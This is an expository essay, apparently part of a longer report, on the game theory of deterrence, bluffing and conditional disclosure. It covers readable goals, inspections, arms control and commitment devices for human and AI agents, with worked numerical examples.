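The winning strategy in Glass's game did well because its opponents could check what it would do. But a state that deters attacks by bluffing does better if nobody can check whether it would carry out its threats.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Suppose a country threatens to answer any nuclear attack with one of its own. If it is attacked anyway, the threat has failed, and retaliating will not undo the damage. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the argument that rational agents therefore cannot seriously intend to retaliate. If that is right, an attacker that knows the country's leaders are rational has no reason to fear retaliation.

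Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that is confident it can deter its rival if it really intends to retaliate. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy humanity. Kavka argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, because the intention may prevent the attack. But a rational and morally good leader cannot form this intention, because such a leader sees conclusive reasons never to act on it. The leader may even have a duty to become a worse person, for example one who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives.

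The problem disappears if the nation can bluff, because deterrence depends only on what the rival believes. Kavka thinks bluffing is usually promising, which means few real situations fit his description. In his example, the nation fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If rivals could read each other's goals, every nation would have to expect its bluffs to be exposed.

Some philosophers deny that retaliation needs a justification of its own. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) says that he and David Gauthier both focus on whether the threat is justified. Gauthier asks whether making the threat is rational, and if it is, he thinks carrying it out needs no separate defence. An attacker would have reason to fear an agent that really decided this way. The credibility problem arises for agents that decide at each step by asking what they can still gain, which is how game theorists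 usually model rational players.

### Hiding among the vengeful

Some defenders would retaliate simply because they want revenge. Suppose the attacker gains 1 if the defender submits and loses 3 if the defender retaliates. Retaliating leaves the defender 1 worse off than submitting, so only defenders that value revenge at more than 1 will do it. The rest are ordinary defenders, who will submit.

Suppose an attacker gains 1 if the defender doesn't retaliate and loses 3 if it does, and only vengeful defenders retaliate. If 30 percent of defenders are vengeful and the attacker can't tell which, an attack is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the attacker attacks nobody. If it can read the defenders' goals, it attacks the 70 percent who aren't vengeful. If only 20 percent are vengeful, attacking an unknown defender is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so an attacker that can't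 read goals attacks everyone and meets retaliation a fifth of the time. An attacker that can read them spares the vengeful defenders, and nobody retaliates.

| Share of defenders that are vengeful | Can the attacker read them? | Defenders attacked | Defenders that retaliate | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 20% | No | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
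| 20% | Yes | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |

Ordinary defenders lose from being read only if more than a quarter of defenders are vengeful. Below that share, the attacker would attack them even without reading their goals. Vengeful defenders never lose from being read, and when they are rare, being read saves them from an attack.

Reading never leads to more fighting in this game, because an attacker who can read defenders attacks only those who will submit. Someone who only wants to prevent fighting therefore has no reason to object to it. But when 30 percent of defenders are vengeful, reading exposes the other 70 percent to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, so someone who also wants to prevent conquest should object.

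An attacker that can't read a defender may try to learn about it by making a small attack first. In *When to Appease and When to Punish* (2024), Levine and Ohanian model a small attack that a larger one may follow. In one kind of equilibrium, different types of defender respond alike, so their response reveals nothing about them. In the other, they respond differently, appeasement is a sign of weakness, and deterrence fails. This fits the revenge game, but Levine and Ohanian say appeasement is a sign of weakness only because deterrence fails, so their result does not show that revealing a defender's type makes deterrence fail.

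### A defender that knows too much

A defender can also benefit from not knowing the attacker's goals. In *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, Gurantz and Hirsch (2017) explain how fear of an adversary's future aims can make a defender's threat of war credible even over something minor.

For example, suppose a challenger could seize a border post worth 1 to the defender, and the defender would lose 3 in a war. The post alone is not worth a war. But 5 percent of challengers are belligerent and would later use the post to launch an attack in which the defender would lose another 10. If the defender threatens war, only a belligerent challenger will take the post, because it expects to fight sooner or later anyway. The defender can therefore infer that a challenger that takes the post is belligerent, and would rather lose 3 by fighting now than 11 in total by yielding. The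 threat is credible, so the other 95 percent of challengers leave the post alone.

If the defender could read the challenger's goals, it would know that most challengers wanted only the post, and it would let them have it rather than fight. If such a challenger knew its goals were readable, it could take the post safely. Learning more about the challenger's goals can therefore weaken the defender's threat.

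The threat can fail even when the challenger's goals are hidden. In another equilibrium, every challenger takes the post, so taking it reveals nothing. The defender then expects to lose 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 by giving way, which is less than it would lose by fighting.

### Fear and the lack of it

Hidden goals led every state to arm in the arming example, but they can prevent every attack in the revenge game. The outcomes differ because decisions to arm were strategic complements, meaning that each state had more reason to arm if it expected others to, while an attacker that expects retaliation has less reason to attack.

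Choices are strategic substitutes when one side's aggression makes aggression less attractive to the other. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) write in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that fear of the opponent causes aggression when choices are complements, while a lack of fear causes it when they are substitutes. Uncertainty can therefore contribute to conflict by spreading fear when choices are complements. When they are substitutes, it can promote peace by restraining greed, as Baliga and Sjöström noted in their earlier chapter.

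The standard example of substitutes is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose two states can each challenge the other over a disputed region or hold back, with these payoffs for the state choosing the row:

| | Rival challenges | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | −5 | 1 |
| Hold back | −1 | 0 |

Suppose also that 30 percent of states always challenge, perhaps because a confrontation distracts voters from trouble at home. If only those states challenge, an ordinary state that can't read its rival expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 from challenging and −0.3 from holding back. Holding back has an even greater advantage if more rivals challenge. Ordinary states therefore always hold back, and in 49 percent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) neither state challenges.

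If the states can read each other, two ordinary states can no longer both hold back in equilibrium, because each could gain 1 by challenging a rival that it knew would hold back. In two of the equilibria, one state challenges and the other holds back. In a third, each challenges with a probability of 20 percent, so 4 percent of these pairs end in conflict. The 9 percent of pairs in which both states always challenge fight whether or not they can read each other.

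Whether choices are complements or substitutes depends partly on how much harm a war would do. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model, they are substitutes if a conflict would do great harm. They are complements if it would do little harm and moving first gives a large advantage, provided that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. The first case fits the idea of the Cold War as a series of games of Chicken. During the dispute over Berlin, Khrushchev argued to an American visitor that the United States did not value the city enough to fight for it. When asked whether the Soviet Union did, he said no, but that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier.

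However, the model assumes that a state can always avoid war by giving way. Baliga and Sjöström add that if states feared a surprise attack instead, each could become more inclined to act aggressively when it expected the other to, provided that conflict was very damaging and moving first gave a large advantage. Nuclear weapons might therefore make doubt about the other side's goals either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether a state that holds back can still be attacked.

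### Deterrence by doubt

A state may face rivals that would attack it out of greed and others that would attack out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström's chapter gives the example of a small country with a secret weapons programme and a large rival. A greedy rival wants the small country's resources and attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed, while a fearful rival attacks if it thinks the country probably has dangerous weapons.

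Suppose the greedy rival attacks if it thinks the chance that the small country is armed is below 40 percent, and the fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If the small country runs a programme with a 50 percent chance of success and never reveals the result, neither rival attacks. If inspectors publish the result, the fearful rival attacks when the country is armed and the greedy one attacks when it is not. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, inspections raise the chance of an attack from zero to 50 percent.

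The rival's doubt about whether the small country is armed depends on the country not knowing the rival's goals. If the country knew that its rival was greedy, it would display any weapons it had, so the rival would take silence as proof that it had none. If it knew that its rival was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it was unarmed, so silence would suggest that it was armed. Reading the rival's goals after the weapons programme has finished would therefore remove the protection this doubt gives the country. Reading them beforehand could help, because the country would not need to arm against a rival that was merely afraid.

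Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein may have wanted to create this kind of doubt in the late 1990s, when he no longer had weapons of mass destruction but did not reveal this. If so, the doubt did not protect him in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq with the stated aim of disarming it. Doubt can also fail in their model. For example, no level of doubt deters both kinds of rival if a fearful one attacks when the chance that the country is armed is above 40 percent and a greedy one attacks when that chance is below 60 percent.

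### When doubt makes weapons dangerous

Doubt can also weaken deterrence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, find that adding weapons always helps to keep the peace between two groups that have complete information, but can have mixed effects when each group has a slightly different picture of their situation.

In their model, the groups repeatedly choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. Let V be the value of lasting peace to each group. A group gets F if it launches a surprise attack, S if it suffers one, and W if both attack at once. F is larger than W, which is larger than S. With complete information, peace is possible if F is no larger than V, because neither group then gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour.

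Now suppose each group makes its own estimate of how valuable peace is at the moment. The estimates may be very accurate, but a group can't be sure that its neighbour's estimate isn't low enough to make the neighbour attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) showed in the working paper version that peace between equally armed groups then requires

(F − V) + (W − S) < 0

The first term, the predatory motive, is what a group gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The second, the pre-emptive motive, is what it gains by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack. Since the second term is always positive, peace is harder to keep than under complete information, even when the estimates are almost exact.

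More weapons reduce the predatory motive because they make war more destructive for the attacker. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, which strengthens the pre-emptive motive. For example, if V is 10:

| Weapons | F | W | S | Predatory motive | Pre-emptive motive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7 | 5 | 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Many rifles | 6 | 3 | −2 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
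| Nuclear weapons | −50 | −52 | −55 | −60 | 3 | −57 |

Peace is possible in all three cases with complete information, but when the groups rely on separate estimates, it fails if both have many rifles. Chassang and Padró i Miquel think this may help explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

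Their model also contradicts some common advice. If both groups have complete information, peacekeepers who would arrive late make war more likely, because the prospect of a long and painful war deters the groups from attacking. The same peacekeepers can help if the groups have separate estimates, because a group that expects some protection has less need to strike first.

This replies to the case for concealment, but it does not show that reading goals would be enough to remove the pre-emptive motive. The groups in this model are unsure how much peace is worth to both of them, rather than about a goal one of them is hiding. Each would have to know the other's estimate, and both would have to know that they both knew.

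### Which threats survive reading

If an attacker can read the defender's goals, a bluff fails, but a threat still works when the defender really wants revenge. A defender that doesn't want revenge may still be able to make its threats credible by giving up control over retaliation. Kavka mentions handing the decision to someone known to be eager to punish, or building a machine that retaliates automatically.

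In the revenge game, a machine of this kind would turn the attacker's gain of 1 into a loss of 3, so the attacker would leave the defender alone. Reading the defender's goals would make no difference, because the machine retaliates regardless of what the defender wants. If the attacker could read the machine, that would help deterrence, since the machine can't deter an attacker that doesn't know about it. The machine works like the rising state's program, except that it enforces a threat instead of a promise. It has to meet the same conditions: the defender must be unable to switch it off after an attack, and it must actually control the weapons.

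A machine may also retaliate after a false alarm. Suppose the defender would lose 2 by submitting to an attack and 50 from an accidental launch. If the defender would certainly be attacked without the machine, the machine is worth having only if the chance of an accident is below 4 percent.

Schelling proposed a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still enter a smaller conflict that might escalate into one. This is the basis of brinkmanship, in which each side tries to make the other back down by letting the danger to both grow. An opponent who can read the leader's goals need not see such a threat as a bluff, because it does not depend on anyone wanting a nuclear war.

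*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) shows how deterrence can work even when every state's goals are known. In its model, a defender first decides how heavily to arm. A challenger then decides whether to contest some territory, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Neither would launch nuclear weapons on purpose over this territory, but any war between them might escalate by accident. Wars between evenly matched sides last longer, which gives accidents more time to happen.

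To deter the challenger, the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to lose more than it gains from war. In a simplified case, suppose the territory is worth v to each state, and each loses k for every unit of time they fight. The defender wins with probability p, and the war lasts p(1 − p) on average. The defender expects pv − kp(1 − p) from fighting, which is positive if p is above 1 − v/k. The challenger expects (1 − p)v − kp(1 − p), which is negative if p is above v/k. A risk of nuclear accidents raises k, since it adds an expected loss for every unit of time at war.

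Suppose k is 2 without any nuclear risk and 2.5 with it. The last three columns give the lowest value of p that the defender needs:

| Value of the territory to each state | Nuclear risk? | To be willing to fight | To make war too costly for the challenger | To deter the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | No | 60% | 40% | 60% |
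| 0.8 | Yes | 68% | 32% | 68% |

When both states value the territory highly, the risk of accidents helps the defender, because the defender is willing to fight anyway and the challenger now has more to fear. Schram gives West Germany as a likely example. When neither state values the territory much, the risk makes the defender less willing to fight, and the challenger knows this, so the defender has to arm more heavily to compensate. Schram suggests that this may help explain why the United States did not use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

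Schram also considers a defender that can choose the level of risk when it arms. It chooses a higher risk if the challenger needs more persuading, and a lower one if its willingness to fight is in doubt. But if the defender could still reduce the risk after a war began, it would want to, and a challenger that could read its goals would expect it to. A threat that leaves something to chance therefore works against such a challenger only if neither side can remove the risk once they start fighting.

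In another version, the challenger does not know how much the defender values the territory. Some defenders that care little about it then arm as heavily as those that care a lot, and the challenger leaves both kinds alone, even though those that care little would not fight if challenged. Reading the defenders' goals would expose these bluffs. In other cases, defenders that care a lot arm more heavily than they otherwise would so that the challenger can tell them apart from bluffers. They would not need the extra arms if the challenger could read their goals.

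Being read might also prevent some wars. In the model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015), a defender can show resolve by raising the risk of escalation. Schram points out that this harms the defender only if a war breaks out, so in the model some wars have to happen for the signal to be believable. A challenger that could read the defender's resolve would not need the signal.

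The risk of accidents also has to be real. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a security policy discussion, notes that brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility that leaders will stumble into war. If a challenger could inspect both sides' command systems and found that an accident was very unlikely, it would have little to fear from one. Leaders' emotions are another source of chance. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, argues that emotions can affect bargaining in ways that contradict the rational theory. A challenger might know exactly what a leader wants and still be unable to predict what that leader will do when frightened or angry.

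## Would agents agree to be read?

A defender that is bluffing has an obvious reason to hide its goals, but refusing to be read may expose the bluff anyway. A defender that really would retaliate has nothing to hide, so it will probably let attackers read its goals if it can. Attackers will then suspect that any defender that refuses is bluffing.

### How silence gives agents away

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981.

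Suppose A and B have agreed to divide a territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning a war over it. B's chance is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and only B knows which. B can prove its chance to A or stay silent, but it can't fake a proof. If B stayed silent whatever its chance was, A would estimate that chance at 50 percent and give B half the territory.

A B with an 80 percent chance does better by proving it. A then knows that a silent B has a chance of 20, 40 or 60 percent, so it gives silent Bs the average, 40 percent. Bs with a 60 percent chance then do better by disclosing too. The average for silent Bs falls to 30 percent, so Bs with a 40 percent chance also disclose. Only the weakest Bs stay silent, so A can identify them and gives them 20 percent of the territory instead of 50. Weak types also lost from being read in the earlier bargaining examples, but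 here they can't avoid the loss by refusing to be read.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this argument to AGIs (AI systems with general abilities). The strongest AGIs would reveal their strength or resolve first, to make weaker rivals give in.

Unravelling can stop early if agents must give something up to disclose. Suppose B must give up the equivalent of 15 percent of the territory to prove its chance. Bs with an 80 or 60 percent chance still disclose, but a B with a 40 percent chance would get 25 percent by disclosing. It does better to stay silent and get 30 percent, the same share as the weakest B.

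It can also stop early if A doesn't know whether B is able to disclose. Suppose half of all Bs, regardless of strength, cannot prove how strong they are. A silent B may then be weak, or strong but unable to prove it, and A gives silent Bs about 43 percent. A B with a 40 percent chance therefore stays silent even if it has proof. A B with an 80 percent chance and no proof also gets 43 percent, so it may prefer to fight.

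Some agents gain nothing from proving what they are, because the side making the only offer will give them no more than the minimum they would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* examines disclosure in such situations, including pricing and policy negotiations, and finds that an equilibrium in which agents reveal nothing can exist alongside one in which they reveal everything. An agent may even be worse off for having evidence, because others can then hold its silence against it.

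### When inspectors learn too much

Disclosure can also reveal more than an agent wants to prove. In the example DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted from Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, inspectors who measure an army also learn where to strike it.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war against A is 30 percent if its army is weak and 70 percent if it is strong, and war costs each side 0.1. A weak B will then accept any offer of at least 0.2, and a strong B any offer of at least 0.6. A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is strong. Offering 0.2 gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, while offering 0.6, which either type would accept, leaves A with 0.4. As in the earlier bargaining example, A makes the low offer, and B fights if it is strong.

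B also has a vulnerable point, which A thinks is equally likely to be in either of two places. A can make a surprise attack on one of these places whether or not there is a war. If A picks the right place, it gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2. If it picks the wrong one, A loses 0.3. Without inspections, A would lose 0.1 on average by attacking, so it doesn't.

A strong B that let inspectors in would get an offer of 0.6, but A would then attack the vulnerable point, leaving B with 0.4. It expects 0.6 if it refuses and fights, so it refuses. A weak B refuses too, since inspection would reduce its payoff from 0.2 to nothing. Because both types refuse, A can't infer from a refusal that B is weak, and war still follows 40 percent of the time.

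Part of the difficulty is that A has no worst case to assume about where B is vulnerable. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, other researchers have shown that everyone discloses if there is no cycle of types in which each wants A to mistake it for the next. In the territory example, every B wants A to think it is stronger, so there is no cycle. But a B that is vulnerable in the north wants A to think it is vulnerable in the south, and vice versa, so these two types form a cycle.

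DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in a longer version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, that the problem disappears if B can prove its strength without revealing the vulnerable point. A strong B would then disclose, and A would know that a silent B was weak. But because A makes the only offer, a strong B would get 0.6 whether it disclosed or fought, so it might need a small reward for disclosing.

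Agents that can disclose one fact at a time do not always do so. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a contest in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firms can reveal their values before bidding, but in one equilibrium neither does. A firm with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.32, wins 80 percent of the time and expects a profit of 0.32. If both firms revealed their values and the one with the lower value agreed to bid nothing, the same firm could win with a tiny bid whenever its value was higher, and its expected profit would be almost 0.64.

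### Disclosing on conditions

As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only to a counterpart that has bound itself to reciprocate and not to misuse what it learns. In the war example, B would admit inspectors only if A had already bound itself to make a specific offer for each level of strength the inspectors might find, and not to attack B's vulnerable point.

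For example, A might promise 0.25 to a weak B and 0.65 to a strong one:

| | A's average payoff | Weak B gets | Strong B gets | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60, by fighting | 40% |
| Inspection, and A can use whatever it learns | 0.74 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Inspection under a binding agreement | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0% |

A would most like B to submit to inspection unconditionally, but B would refuse. The binding agreement leaves A and both types of B better off than they would be without inspection. It has to fix the terms as well as rule out the surprise attack. If it only ruled out the attack, A could use what it learned about B's strength to offer each type the least it would accept.

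To make such agreements work, each side submits a commitment device, which could be a computer program of the kind used in a program equilibrium. Each device reads the other side's device. If the other device is the agreed one, it discloses its owner's private information and carries out the agreement. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other side.

In the example, if A submits a different device, B punishes it by staying closed and rejecting every offer. A then expects 0.44 from war, less than the 0.59 it gets from the agreement. If B submits a different device, A can punish it by offering nothing. B then expects 0.2 from war if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, in both cases less than it gets from the agreement.

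### Why liars are no longer a problem

If B could claim to be strong without proving it, a weak B would do so to get 0.65 instead of 0.25. Agreements that rely on such claims must therefore ensure that no type gains by pretending to be another, a constraint economists call incentive compatibility. With conditional disclosure, A's device reads B's actual strength. A weak B can refuse to disclose, but refusing counts as breaking the agreement and triggers the punishment. The agreement therefore only has to give each type more than it would get under punishment.

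Forges (2013) worked out in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* what conditional commitments can achieve when nobody can verify anyone's type. The constraint then remains, and it can rule out peace. Any peaceful agreement must give weak and strong Bs the same share on average, since a weak B could always claim whatever a strong B would get. A strong B won't accept less than 0.6, so A would keep at most 0.4 and would rather fight for 0.44.

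As in the earlier examples, peace is possible without verification if strong types are common enough. If half of all Bs were strong, A would expect only 0.4 from war and could accept an agreement that gave every B 0.6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for conditional disclosure. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that the players could produce it by some joint plan, which may depend on their types and on chance.
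- It is interim individually rational. Each type of each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it and kept their own types hidden.

Forges's result has the same two conditions plus the truth-telling constraint. Without that constraint, Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller could make every worthwhile trade.

To prove that any payoffs meeting the two conditions are possible, suppose every player submits a device that discloses the player's type to everyone who submitted the same device, and follows the plan if all the players did. Everyone then learns everyone's type and carries out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other, which lets them coordinate a punishment, but they disclose nothing to the deviator. By the second condition, no type of the deviator can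 then expect more than the plan would have given it, so nobody gains by deviating.

Conversely, every equilibrium gives each type at least what it can guarantee itself under any punishment. If some type got less, it could gain by switching to a device that took its best action against the others, so the original devices would not be in equilibrium.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that players can prove their types, that their devices are readable and binding, and that players can coordinate their random choices by observing the same signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and power to commit. They present the theorem as an ideal against which to measure real bargaining.

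The devices in the proof also have to recognise each other exactly, like the programs that cooperate only with identical copies. To remove this requirement, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that builds on Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability it discloses and cooperates outright, and otherwise it first checks what the other program would disclose and do. A player can gain a little by deviating, because the program sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does so 5 percent of the time, the gain is at most about 11 percent of the highest payoff in the game. At 1 percent, the limit falls to about 2 percent.

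Showing the other side a program may give away private information. An opponent that reads B's code to check B's promises might also find B's vulnerable point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for B's strategy separate from B's private information. Alternatively, two AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies could inspect each other fully but report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would have to trust the box, so they would need to verify it instead of each other.

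*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton share the second worry. Two neural networks trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments, so their developers might have to coordinate beforehand.

### Why capable agents might still stay closed

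Clifton gives three reasons why advanced AI systems might fight even though they could one day copy themselves, inspect each other's copies and bind their successors.

One obstacle is pressure to act before the tools exist. A system may be able to build a more transparent successor, but a rival may gain a decisive lead if this takes a long time. In the war example, A gains only 0.03 from the binding agreement, so it would not wait for the tools if it would lose more than that by waiting.

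Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or design a successor. They would then be little better than people at solving these problems.

The last is a limit on computation. It may be impossible to summarise how willing a very complex agent is to fight. The only way to find out might be to simulate what it would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. Even then, the other side might doubt that it had seen the agent's real private information.

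Clifton concludes that agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to, because an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can. This goes too far, since agents might not choose that equilibrium. Clifton himself lists this failure as a separate cause of conflict, though he thinks it unlikely. He also warns that partial progress could make things worse. For example, agents that become better at making credible commitments may make more threats.

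### The same problem in arms control

States have long faced a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors look wherever they like because inspections that prove they are complying with an arms agreement may also expose their weaknesses. This is their explanation for why states spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 when agreements to limit arms could have left them better off. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

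Suppose B would gain 0.3 by arming secretly, but would lose 0.2 if inspectors caught it. Inspectors would have to catch cheating at least 60 percent of the time to deter B. More thorough inspections also show A where to strike. Suppose A would attack once inspections could catch 75 percent of cheating. Any level between 60 and 75 percent would then support an agreement. If B kept more of its secrets at the inspected sites, so that A would attack at 50 percent, no level of inspection would both deter B from arming and keep A from attacking.

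Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value. Inspections could then be made thorough enough to deter B from cheating, however much it stood to gain.

Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with them. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. They reasoned as A does when silence identifies the weakest Bs, but Iraq also had reason to resist inspections to protect Saddam from being overthrown.

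This account conflicts with Baliga and Sjöström's suggestion that Saddam wanted to keep his rivals in doubt. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence that Saddam was trying to deter Iran by keeping it in doubt, and much evidence against it. Coe and Vaynman also think there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. This claim is less certain, because it assumes the United States would have left a disarmed Saddam in power.

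Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could reveal most cheating. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had become. British ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

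In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, but later realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower ones. American negotiators had devised a sensor that let each side show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. This is like B proving its strength without revealing its vulnerable point.

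Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk. They concluded that their military had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so a government's claim that inspections would endanger it may be unreliable. This makes it harder to measure how many agreements the problem has prevented. Coe and Vaynman studied rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they don't estimate how much of that spending safe inspections would have prevented.

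A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state was complying, much as the sealed box would report only the agreed results. Both states would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep spies out, and the reported CIA activity in Iraq gave states reason to doubt this. Satellites can make inspections unnecessary for some weapons, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making possible the first strategic arms agreement in the 1970s. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI may not always make arms control easier, because the information that verifies an agreement can also give the other side a military advantage.

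## Would agents change their goals because others can read them?

An agent that can't hide its goals may still be able to change them. In the revenge game, an attacker gains 1 if the defender submits and loses 3 if the defender retaliates. Suppose the defender loses 2 by submitting and 3 by retaliating. A defender that cares only about these losses will submit, so an attacker that can read its goals will attack. If the defender could make itself value revenge at more than 1, and let the attacker see this, the attacker would leave it alone. The defender would never have to take revenge, so it would be better off even by its old goals.

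The attacker could change its goals too. If it gave itself a visible taste for conquest worth more than 3, it would attack even a defender that was sure to retaliate. The table shows how each side would do, judged by the goals it started with:

| | Ordinary attacker | Attacker that loves conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defender | Defender submits (attacker 1, defender −2) | Defender submits (attacker 1, defender −2) |
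| Vengeful defender | No attack (0 each) | War (−3 each) |

The side that changes first has the advantage. Once the attacker loves conquest, the defender does better to stay ordinary and lose 2 than to become vengeful and lose 3. Once the defender is vengeful, the attacker does better to stay ordinary. But if both change at the same time, they go to war, and all they learn from reading each other's goals is that neither will back down.

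### Appointing someone with different goals

A government or a company can't easily change its own goals, but it can hand a decision to someone with different goals, like the eager punisher Kavka mentioned. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Schelling described the idea in 1960.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model two rival firms whose owners want only profit. Each owner first decides how far to base their manager's pay on profit and how far on sales revenue. The managers then see each other's contracts and decide how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price.

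For example, suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers care only about profit, each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 400. Now suppose the first owner bases 30 percent of the manager's pay on sales revenue, which ignores costs. This manager acts as if a unit cost only 28 to make, and raises output to 28 units. The rival's manager sees the contract, expects a lower price and cuts output to 16. The first firm's profit rises to 448 and the rival's falls to 256.

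The rival's owner faces the same temptation. The table gives the first firm's profit:

| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| First owner rewards profit only | 400 | 256 |
| First owner also rewards sales | 448 | 288 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, so both do it and each earns 288 instead of 400. Customers gain because the price falls to 52.

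The contracts influence the rival only because its manager can see them. An owner would do even better by faking one. If the first owner showed the rival a contract that rewards sales but secretly told their own manager to maximise profit, the firm would earn 324 instead of 288.

Fershtman and Judd found the opposite pattern when firms sell similar products and compete on price. Suppose each firm's sales are 43 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 10. If managers care only about profit, they charge 21 and each firm earns 242. But each owner gains by slightly penalising their manager for sales, because a manager who visibly prefers high prices encourages the rival's manager to charge more. Both then charge 22 and each firm earns 252, this time at the customers' expense.

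The two cases differ because output decisions are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements. A visibly aggressive manager is an advantage when firms choose output, because one firm produces less when the other produces more, but a visibly gentle manager is better when they choose prices, since each firm follows the other's price increases. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, find that the owners' dilemma can disappear if owners and managers bargain over the managers' contracts.

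### Preferences that spread because they pay

A goal can become common for strategic reasons without anyone choosing it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites combined results from three experiments in which 43 percent of proposers offered half, and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the money.

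In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari explained how a taste for rejecting unfair offers could spread. In their approach, people act rationally on the preferences they have, and preferences that earn more money become more common over time. Suppose there are 2 units to divide and the proposer can offer either 1 or 0.1. If proposers can recognise responders who would reject 0.1 out of spite, they offer 1 to those responders and 0.1 to everyone else, so the spiteful responders earn ten times as much as the others.

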